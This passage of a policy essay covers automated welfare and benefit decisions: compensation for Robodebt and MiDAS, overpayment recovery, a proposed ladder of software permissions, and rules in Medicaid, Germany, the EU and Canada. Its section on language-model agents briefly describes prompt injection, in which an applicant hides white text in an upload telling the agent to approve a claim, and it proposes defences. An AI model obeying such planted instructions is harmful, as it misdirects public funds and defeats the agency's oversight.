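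| Scheme | Period of the errors | Start of compensation | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, first settlement | 2015–2019 | 2022 | About A$263 on average, plus refunds |
| Robodebt, Knox settlement | 2015–2019 | October 2026 at the earliest | A$1,000, A$1,750 or an individual sum |
| Michigan | 2013–2015 | Early 2024 | About US$6,250 on average before fees, plus refunds |
| Netherlands | Mainly the 2010s | 2021 | At least €30,000, including refunds |
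| Australian job seekers | 2020–2025 | Invitations from October 2026 | Depends on the loss |

### Making a past error lawful

A government can also limit what it owes by changing the law. For years, Australian officials unlawfully used a method called income apportionment when they did not know in which fortnight someone had earned their pay. A 2025 Act validates past benefit decisions that would otherwise be invalid only because officials used this method, but it does not validate Robodebt's income averaging (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025).

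People with affected debts can apply for a small payment until 29 January 2027. According to TasCOSS's *Australian Government*, someone with a debt of A$5,000 or more gets A$600, which is at most 12% of the debt. Many of these people may have owed most of the money, so A$600 is not necessarily too little. But accepting the payment means giving up the right to sue over the use of apportionment for that debt, and few people can judge what that right is worth without a lawyer.

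### When the payer's mistake favours the claimant

Suppose an agency enters the wrong rent and pays a tenant 50 a month too much for two years. She gave the right figure, had no reason to suspect an error and spent the money on food. If the agency recovers the 1,200, she has to live on less than she is entitled to, because of the agency's mistake. If it waives the debt, taxpayers bear the loss.

Under British law, who pays for an overpayment depends on the benefit. For many older benefits, the Department for Work and Pensions can recover the money only if the claimant misrepresented or failed to disclose something. For Universal Credit, a 2012 law made overpayments recoverable even when officials entirely caused the error. The department can waive the debt but does so only in exceptional cases. In 2023, the High Court ruled that the department had unlawfully refused to waive a debt of more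 than £8,000. The claimant had questioned her payments, and staff had assured her that she was entitled to them.

US Social Security law is more generous to people who acted in good faith. The agency may not recover an overpayment from someone who was without fault if recovery would be unfair or would take money they need for ordinary living expenses. Claimants usually have to request this waiver and give details of their finances, even when the agency made the mistake. In 2025, the agency raised the standard amount it withholds to recover retirement and disability overpayments from 10% of the monthly benefit to 50%. A pensioner on $1,500 a month would lose $750 instead of $150 unless she asked for a waiver or a lower rate.

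Australian law requires the government to waive a debt caused solely by its own error if the person received the money in good faith and certain timing conditions are met. Because the error must be solely the government's, a claimant who contributed to it even slightly can lose this protection.

Carer's Allowance, a British benefit for people who look after someone with a disability, shows how claimants and the government can both contribute to a debt. In 2024–25, a carer could earn £151 a week after permitted deductions and keep the full £81.90 weekly benefit, but anyone who earned a pound more lost all of it. A carer who exceeded the limit by £1 a week for a year would therefore owe £4,258.80 on £52 of extra earnings. Carers had to report changes in their earnings, but the Department for Work and Pensions also received alerts from tax records. For years it investigated only about half of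 these alerts, so debts grew when it could have stopped them.

An independent review led by Liz Sayce criticised this in November 2025. It also found that the department's guidance on averaging irregular earnings had been wrong. The rules for this allowance permit averaging. A carer who earns £200 one week and £90 the next averages £145, which is under the limit, but would lose the allowance every other week if staff looked at each week separately. The government agreed to reassess about 200,000 cases and expected to reduce or cancel around 26,000 debts.

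The best argument for recovery is that people should not keep public money they were not entitled to, especially if they noticed the error and stayed silent. But an agency that can always recover the money has less reason to find its mistakes early. One compromise would be to let the agency recover overpayments caused by official error from the past three months, and older ones only if it proved that the claimant knew about the error. In the rent example, the tenant would repay 150 and the agency would absorb the other 1,050.

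### Why suppliers and officials seldom pay

Four people in Michigan sued CSG and FAST, two companies that had worked on the MiDAS software, and settled for US$180,000 in total, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Both companies said they would have won at trial, and FAST said the claimants had conceded that it was not responsible. The state's settlement was over 100 times larger, and the state also planned to spend US$78 million on replacing MiDAS.

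A supplier's contract is with the agency, so a claimant usually cannot sue for breach of it. The agency can sue, but the supplier can answer that the software worked as ordered if the agency approved the rules that caused the harm. Many technology contracts also cap the supplier's liability. If suppliers had to pay for every error, they would raise their prices to cover the risk, and it would be unfair to them when an agency had ignored their warnings. Suppliers have a weaker excuse for faults they knew about or should have found in testing.

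Officials have stronger protection. In the United States, qualified immunity shielded two Michigan supervisors from damages. In Australia, the Knox claimants accused five senior officials of misfeasance, which would have required proof of what each one knew. Beach thought proving misfeasance carried risks, but that if the claimants succeeded, holding the government liable for its officials would have been "smooth sailing". Government liability helps claimants, because no official could pay hundreds of millions of dollars, but it also means that taxpayers pay.

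Large projects also divide knowledge between people. In the jobseeker case, policy staff and lawyers each relied on the other group's understanding, and nobody considered how the new law affected the software. This division makes it hard to prove that any one person knew the scheme was unlawful.

If officials were personally liable for honest mistakes, fear of bankruptcy could make them delay every difficult decision, which would also hurt claimants. A government could instead charge compensation to the department that made the error. If a central fund pays the compensation, the department can keep the money it saved by wrongly refusing claims.

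### Paying people without a claim

An agency that took money from someone already knows how much it took and when, and often has their bank details. In the first Robodebt settlement, the agency itself identified eligible people and paid them, as Services Australia's *Implementation Plan for Settlement Distribution Scheme* (2021) describes. The Knox settlement required people to register, and only about 34.4% did. Beach accepted that many of those who did not register might struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. Any leftover compensation goes back to the government, so the government could save money when victims do not apply.

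The main objection to automatic payment is cost. Paying A$1,750 to each of the 394,000 people who shared the first settlement would cost about A$690 million, far more than the Knox fund. A flat payment would also give someone who was briefly annoyed the same amount as someone who lost their home.

A smaller automatic payment would have been affordable. The parties originally proposed a range starting at A$750. Paying that to all 394,000 people would have cost about A$296 million and left about A$144 million for people with larger losses. Those people would probably have received less than under the present scheme, but people who never registered would have received A$750.

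Automatic payments could also reduce administrative costs. Running the Knox settlement may cost up to A$60 million, or A$480 for each person who registered. Much of that cost would remain, because someone would still have to assess illnesses and trace people who have moved or died. But it makes little sense to spend as much as A$480 deciding whether to pay someone A$1,000.

A standard payment for every confirmed error would also change the agency's incentives. In the earlier example, refusing a claim saved the agency money whenever there was more than about a 2% chance that the claimant was not entitled. If the agency had to pay 1,000 for each confirmed error, and audits and appeals found half of all errors, that threshold would rise to about 34%. The agency would have more reason to check before refusing, but also more reason not to admit mistakes. Someone outside the agency would therefore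 have to confirm them.

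## What an automated system should be allowed to do

Appeals, audits and compensation deal with errors after they happen. Governments can also prevent some errors by limiting what software may do on its own. Since errors against the claimant usually do more harm than errors in the claimant's favour, these limits can be looser for approving a claim than for refusing or reducing one.

### A ladder of permissions

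The table lists eight things an automated system might do, from least to most dangerous for the claimant. It is a proposal that no country has adopted in full, though several laws contain parts of it.

| Step | What the agency must show first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Remind or pre-fill | The form is accurate and easy to correct | Software |
| Grant | Reliable records satisfy every condition, and random checks of earlier grants find few errors | Software |
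| Flag for a look | Flags find more errors than random selection and do not unfairly single out a group | Software ranks the files, and staff decide which cases to open |
| Request evidence | The agency has searched its own records, and the answer could change the result | Software for standard questions, staff for the rest |
| Suspend | Specific evidence shows the payment is probably wrong, and the claimant has had a chance to reply | Staff |
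| Refuse | The claimant fails a stated condition, and the agency has asked about that point | Staff |
| Declare a debt | Evidence covers each period in which the agency says it overpaid | Staff, with no collection during an appeal |
| Find fraud | Evidence shows both a false statement and intent | A trained investigator who has heard the claimant, and a tribunal for any penalty |

Even a pre-filled form can do harm. Robodebt's online system showed people their annual pay, and many confirmed it without knowing that this would create a debt. A form should explain what the agency will do with each answer.

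A flag does no harm until someone acts on it. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel classes the decision to start an investigation as an exercise of judgement, like deciding whether someone has made reasonable efforts. A system can use scores to rank files, but an official should read a file before opening a case.

Requests for evidence become dangerous when a missed deadline triggers the next step. If a claimant does not reply, the software should try another channel, such as the phone, and then pass the case to staff. That rule would have prevented Michigan's MiDAS from making a fraud finding because a claimant did not answer a questionnaire.

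Software should not suspend payments on its own, with one exception. If someone changes the bank details on 40 accounts within an hour, the software should hold payments to those accounts immediately, because the delay protects the claimants. The hold should end after two working days unless a member of staff extends it.

In this table, "staff" means people who have the time and authority to disagree with the software, and who have evidence the software did not use. The HMRC staff who suspended Child Benefit would not have met this standard, because they relied on the same incomplete travel records as the data match.

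Employers could follow the same order. Payroll software could add pay automatically when the time clock shows a longer shift, but it would need the worker's confirmation before deducting a meal break. Leave software could approve a request on its own, but a person would have to check the original time records before refusing one.

### Systems that can only approve

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, already uses software that sorts visitor visa applications and approves the eligibility part of some straightforward ones. The software cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and officers learn in training that the lack of an automatic approval is not a reason to refuse. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), the department began using the software in 2018 for applications from China and India and extended it to all other countries in 2022.

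A separate tool looks for patterns in past fraud and flags applications that may need more verification. The department does not give the tool's results directly to the officers who decide those applications, so that no officer refuses an application merely because the tool flagged it.

A benefits agency could use the same design, although a visa is not an entitlement in the way a benefit is. The design would treat people unequally, because those whose circumstances fit the rules would be approved quickly while everyone else waited for an officer. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the department keeps the rules internal to prevent fraud and routinely compares the results with full human reviews. Outsiders therefore have to trust the department to check whether the rules make the right people wait.

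Austria pays family allowance without an application. Explanatory notes to a draft law, published by the Austrian Parliament, say that such procedures can make it easier for people to get what the state owes them. These procedures help people who would never have applied, whom appeals and most audits miss. A person must approve other decisions under Austria's general administrative procedure law.

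### Medicaid renewals

Medicaid in the United States is the clearest legal example of treating decisions in a person's favour differently from decisions against them. States must regularly check that each person still qualifies. They must first attempt an "ex parte" renewal, which uses information they already have or can get from other databases, without contacting the person. Through this process, states "may only renew eligibility", according to CMS's *Basic Requirements for Conducting Ex Parte Renewals of Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility* (2024). Before they end someone's cover, reduce benefits or raise charges because of what the data show, they must contact the person and offer a chance to provide new information.

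CMS gives the example of Henry, a disabled man in a state where the limits are $1,255 a month in income and $2,000 in assets. The state finds wages of $925 and savings of $350. It assumes that his second car is still worth the $1,600 it verified last year, which brings his assets to $1,950. The state must renew his cover and send him a notice listing the facts it used, so that he can correct any that are wrong.

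If the bank data had shown savings of $450, Henry's assets would have come to $2,050. The state would then have had to ask him before ending his cover, because the car might have lost value or he might have spent the money since.

A related regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Use of information and requests of additional information from individuals*, limits when states can ask people for more information or paperwork. If a person reports $900 a month, the data show $1,100 and the limit is $1,255, the state must treat the two figures as compatible because both are under the limit. If the data show $1,300, it must ask for an explanation or other information. It can require documents only when electronic data are unavailable and a data match would not be effective. In judging whether a match would be effective, it must consider the risks of approving ineligible people and of denying eligible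 ones. States must also accept a person's own word when documents don't exist or are hard to get, for example after a natural disaster, although citizenship and immigration status have separate rules.

The same regulation requires states to accept statements about some assets from people applying for help with Medicare costs, and allows states to check those statements after approving the claim. But the 2025 budget law barred the federal government from enforcing that part until late 2034.

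Medicaid's protection has a large gap. When a state cannot renew someone's cover from data, it sends a form, and it can end the cover if the form isn't returned. Most families and working-age adults get at least 30 days to return it. Between 2023 and 2024, when states resumed renewals after a pandemic pause, over 25 million people lost Medicaid. By KFF's count, about 69% of them lost it for procedural reasons such as an unreturned form. Some had other insurance or no longer qualified, but the states had not established that. According to CMS, people in the main income-based groups can have their case reconsidered without a new application if they send the missing information within 90 days, but they have to find out in time to do so.

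Software also undermined the rule in 2023, when around 30 states had programmed their systems to renew a household only if the data confirmed that everyone in it qualified. If a mother's income was unclear, her child could lose cover even though the data showed that the child qualified under the higher income limits for children. States restored cover to about half a million people. Designers should run the approval test separately for each person.

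Starting at the end of 2026, the 2025 budget law requires states to check the eligibility of most adults covered by Medicaid's expansion every six months instead of every twelve. Renewing more people from data will reduce the number who lose coverage because of a form.

### Laws on medical denials

Some US states have applied a similar rule to health insurers. Software may approve treatment, but only a qualified clinician may refuse it as medically unnecessary. DHInsights reports that nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026.

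KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes how state laws on insurers' use of AI differ. Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make the denial and forbids insurers from relying only on an automated process. Alabama requires AI tools to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. California requires insurers to review their tools' accuracy periodically, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect insurers' tools at any time.

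These laws leave many patients out. States generally cannot regulate health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance, and most Americans with health cover through work are in such plans. Nearly all the laws also apply only to decisions about medical necessity, so an insurer that refuses a treatment because the policy excludes it may not need to involve a clinician, even if the software applied the exclusion by mistake.

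Legislation often leaves the clinician's role vague too. In KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials*, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a person to sign off on what the AI proposes, without specifying what that involves. A doctor who signs one denial per second could satisfy such a law. A better law would require the clinician to read the patient's record and write down which coverage condition the patient doesn't meet.

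The laws may not last, because the Trump administration wants Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving general consumer protection in place. According to KFF, it is unclear which state protections would survive.

### Germany and the GDPR

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows fully automated decisions only if legislation permits them and the official has no discretion or room for judgement. Broadcasters can fully automate notices about the household fee for public broadcasting on these terms, according to Gesetze Bayern's *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*. Many of those notices demand money, so German law allows software to make some adverse decisions.

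The German test would have ruled out Australia's automatic cancellations of jobseeker payments, because Parliament had given officials discretion that the software did not apply. It would have done less to prevent Robodebt, because working out how much someone earned in a fortnight involves no discretion. The false debts came from bad evidence about those earnings.

Germany has a separate rule for social benefits, in section 31a of the tenth book of its social code. It permits full automation when there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must also consider relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automated process would miss. A similar rule in Australian aged care would cover information in the notes box, which the funding algorithm doesn't use.

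The German approach does expose a weakness in the ladder. Suppose a benefit is for adults, and a claimant truthfully enters a date of birth that makes him 17. Having an official confirm the refusal wastes time that other claimants need. Software could reasonably refuse a claim when the claimant's own answer fails a simple condition, as long as it first asks whether the answer is right and lets the claimant correct it later without an appeal. It should not refuse a claim when the disqualifying fact comes only from a data match.

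Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions when a contract requires such a decision, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. A government can therefore automate refusals by passing such a law.

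In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency might breach Article 22 if its staff stopped payments whenever a risk score was high, even if a person formally decided each case. This reasoning applies less clearly to the Dutch childcare model, because the staff who made the decisions never saw the scores.

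### The EU AI Act and Canada's directive

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Agencies and suppliers will have to manage risks, check data quality, keep logs and provide for human oversight. Because the Act puts all these uses in the same category, an agency that uses AI only to pay people faster will have much the same duties as one that uses it to revoke benefits.

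These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national oversight bodies were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A city could therefore introduce a fraud model in 2027 and have almost three years before the duties apply.

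The Act also covers only AI, which it defines as systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so the Act would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging or Michigan's fraud logic trees.

Canada's rules cover more kinds of software. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they apply to systems that decide a case and to those that only give an officer a score, summary or recommendation, whether they use AI or fixed rules. Software that only calculates, or applies a clear legal condition such as a minimum age, is exempt. The Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's main child benefit, is also exempt.

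Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments score each system with a questionnaire that places it in one of four impact levels. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without a person, but at the two higher levels a human must make the final decision. The questionnaire considers how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed. This makes sense for benefits, because a late payment may be reversible while an eviction is not.

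The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* allows up to 169 points for risk and deducts 15% from a system's score if the department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards. A system that scores 90 points, or 53%, is in the third level, but the deduction lowers its score to 76.5, or 45%, and moves it to the second, where the final decision doesn't need a human. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, which makes a system look safer when the question is about risk.

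The directive does treat denials differently. At higher levels, a department that denies someone a benefit or service must give them an individual explanation. A department that also followed IRCC's practice of never refusing automatically would come close to the ladder.

### Australia's unfinished framework

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions, three years after the Robodebt inquiry recommended one. Its March 2026 drafting guidance covers new legislation, but not systems that already have legal authority. Under the guidance, a system that makes decisions needs express authority from Parliament, and a named person or office must be responsible for the result. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells agencies to get advice from the Attorney-General's Department before proposing to automate anything that involves discretion or evaluation. Parliamentary committees check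 whether a system would apply fixed criteria where each case needs individual consideration. The guidance doesn't distinguish decisions to grant from decisions to refuse.

The government consulted the public in late 2024. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) reports that 90% of survey respondents thought it very important to be able to ask for a review. Only 20 people answered the survey, but the 41 written submissions and the meetings with experts and advocates raised similar concerns.

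In July 2026, ministers promised that the Attorney-General would lead the development of a framework for federal agencies. The promise is one sentence in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* and has no deadline.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, give staff the power to override high-risk ones and provide a fast right to review. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes her saying that the government accepted the inquiry's recommendations but has not implemented them, and that automation is spreading to disability support, social payments and immigration. In September the bill had been seconded but had not reached a vote. Labor has a majority in the lower house, so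 the bill needs government support to pass.

Kate Chaney MP says the government's late fix for aged care covers only cases that are "clearly incorrect". A general power to override automated decisions could therefore help more people in aged care. That power would not have prevented Deanna Amato's Robodebt, because the officer who handled her case was following the department's instructions. A law based on the ladder would have required evidence about each fortnight.

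### Language-model agents in claims work

A language-model agent can carry out a series of steps, such as opening a file, detecting that a payslip is missing and writing to the claimant for it. These steps belong at different points on the ladder, so an agency should authorise each one separately.

The available tests justify giving these systems only a supporting role. Nava's chatbot got about a quarter of open-ended questions about food assistance wrong, and the model tested in Colorado did not clearly improve staff's work. Neither test measured whether claimants got the correct decision. Newer models may do better, so there is reason to test the current model on real files and reconsider this limit if the results improve.

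Small error rates add up over a file. If an agent copies 30 facts per file, with an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, about 26% of files will contain at least one mistake. Many of those mistakes won't affect the result. Staff can catch the rest more easily if the agent links each fact to the page it came from.

| Task | Permission on current evidence |
|---|---|
| Find facts in a file | Yes, with a link to the source of each |
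| Answer questions about the rules | Yes, with the rule quoted, but it may not tell anyone not to apply |
| Ask for missing evidence | Yes, using approved questions, with no automatic penalty for silence |
| Grant a claim | Only if a rules engine confirms it from verified facts |
| Write a refusal letter | Only after a member of staff has decided to refuse |
| Suspend, declare a debt or find fraud | No, though it may collect evidence on both sides |

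Because wrong advice not to apply leaves no refusal to appeal, the agency should keep these conversations and check a random sample of them.

Staff should decide before they see a draft refusal because a fluent, confidently worded letter can persuade them that the case is settled. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) bans generative AI, including language models, from supporting decisions on applications, although it uses such tools to write summaries for other work. A summary can influence a decision as much as a recommendation does. If it leaves out the sentence about a husband's stroke, the official may never look for it. Canada's directive on automated decisions is right to cover summaries that officers use to determine eligibility.

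Agents also create a security problem. A dishonest applicant could hide an instruction in an uploaded document, such as white text telling the agent to approve the claim. The agent that reads documents should therefore not be able to release money, and separate software should check the facts it extracts.

Before granting any of these permissions, an agency should test the agent on past cases in which investigators have established the right answer, and count errors for and against the claimant separately. The test has to be large, because even if an agent makes no errors against the claimant in 300 cases, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1% (at the usual 95% confidence level), or 1,000 in 100,000 claims. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. The agency should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

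### Organised fraud

Criminals can exploit automatic approval by finding a set of answers that works and submitting it thousands of times. During the pandemic, American states paid unemployment aid quickly, partly on applicants' own word, and the GAO later estimated that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion. A critic could fairly say that a system allowed only to approve claims would allow the same kind of fraud.

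An agency can reduce the danger by granting claims automatically only when the evidence comes from someone other than the claimant, such as an employer's payroll report, and by looking for bank accounts that appear on many claims. It can also have staff check a random 2% of claims before payment. If a gang files 500 false claims, staff will check ten of them on average, and the chance that they check none is about 1 in 24,000.

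Random checks are much weaker against individuals, since someone who lies once has a 98% chance of not being checked. Even when staff catch one of the gang's claims, they may not connect it to the other 499. Stricter identity checks stop more fraud but also exclude honest people without a passport or a fixed address. For a benefit with few reliable outside records to check claims against, such as support for people paid in cash, the agency may have to grant claims more slowly or accept more fraud.

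### Grants that turn into debts

A mistaken approval helps the claimant only if the agency doesn't demand the money back. Medicaid is an easy case for automatic approval because the state pays insurers and doctors, so a family covered by mistake doesn't usually end up with a large debt. But someone who receives a cash benefit by mistake for a year may owe thousands.

The agency could bear the cost of its own automatic errors when the claimant gave accurate information and had no reason to suspect a mistake. Every award notice could also list the facts the agency used, as Medicaid's notices do. But many people won't read the notice, and those who do may not know which facts matter. If the law treats their silence as agreement, they become responsible again for finding errors. Waiving the debts these errors create avoids this at taxpayers' expense, and a finance ministry may then insist on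 fewer automatic grants.

### Slow and inaccurate staff

Reserving refusals for staff doesn't help claimants if staff are slow or repeat what the software found. Suppose 1,000 people claim each day and staff can decide 200 claims a day. If software grants 700, staff are left with 300, and the queue grows by 100 a day. That is far better than the 800 a day it would grow by without the software, but the people in the queue may include those with the most complicated lives and the least money.

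The agency could start provisional payments when it misses its deadline, so that the agency bears the cost of delay instead of the claimant. Some of those payments will go to people who turn out not to qualify, and recovering the money would create the debts that the ladder is meant to prevent. An agency with a large backlog might also respond by hastily refusing claims just before the deadline.

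Requiring a human decision does little to improve accuracy and mostly adds delay if staff cannot look for new evidence, for example by phoning the claimant. In that case, the agency should either let staff look for new evidence or stop presenting their approval as a safeguard.

### Models that outperform staff

The hardest objection to keeping the final decision with people is that a model might refuse fewer eligible claimants and approve fewer ineligible ones than staff do. Leaving the decision to staff would then mean refusing more eligible claimants for the sake of a principle.

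Suppose 50,000 eligible and 10,000 ineligible people apply. Staff wrongly refuse 8% of the eligible and wrongly pay 5% of the ineligible, while the model's rates are 4% and 3%. The third row shows what happens if the agency refuses a claim only when staff and the model would both refuse it, assuming their errors are unrelated.

| Who can refuse | Eligible people refused | Ineligible people paid |
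|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 4,000 | 500 |
| The model alone | 2,000 | 300 |
| Only both together | 160 | 785 |

Requiring staff and the better model to agree on a refusal protects claimants without giving the model sole power to refuse. The public pays for 485 more mistaken grants than with the model alone, but 1,840 fewer eligible people are refused. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a false tax record can lead staff and the model to the same error. If staff repeated all of the model's mistaken refusals, the agency would still wrongly refuse 2,000 people.

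Two other reasons favor keeping a person involved, though neither is decisive. One flawed model can repeat the same mistake across a country before anyone notices, while the errors of individual officials vary more. But agencies already cause uniform mistakes through their instructions to staff. Claimants may also want a person to hear them before they lose their income, though some would prefer a correct answer from a machine today to a hearing in eight months.

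An agency that believes its model has reached this point could test it by having the model and staff decide the same claims separately. Investigators would then establish the facts, including for people who did not reply. If the model wrongly refused fewer people than staff did in every large group of claimants, legislators would have good grounds to let it make simple refusals, with a quick human review for anyone who asked. Fraud findings should be the last decisions automated, because they depend on what someone intended, which investigators can rarely establish reliably enough to check the model's answers.
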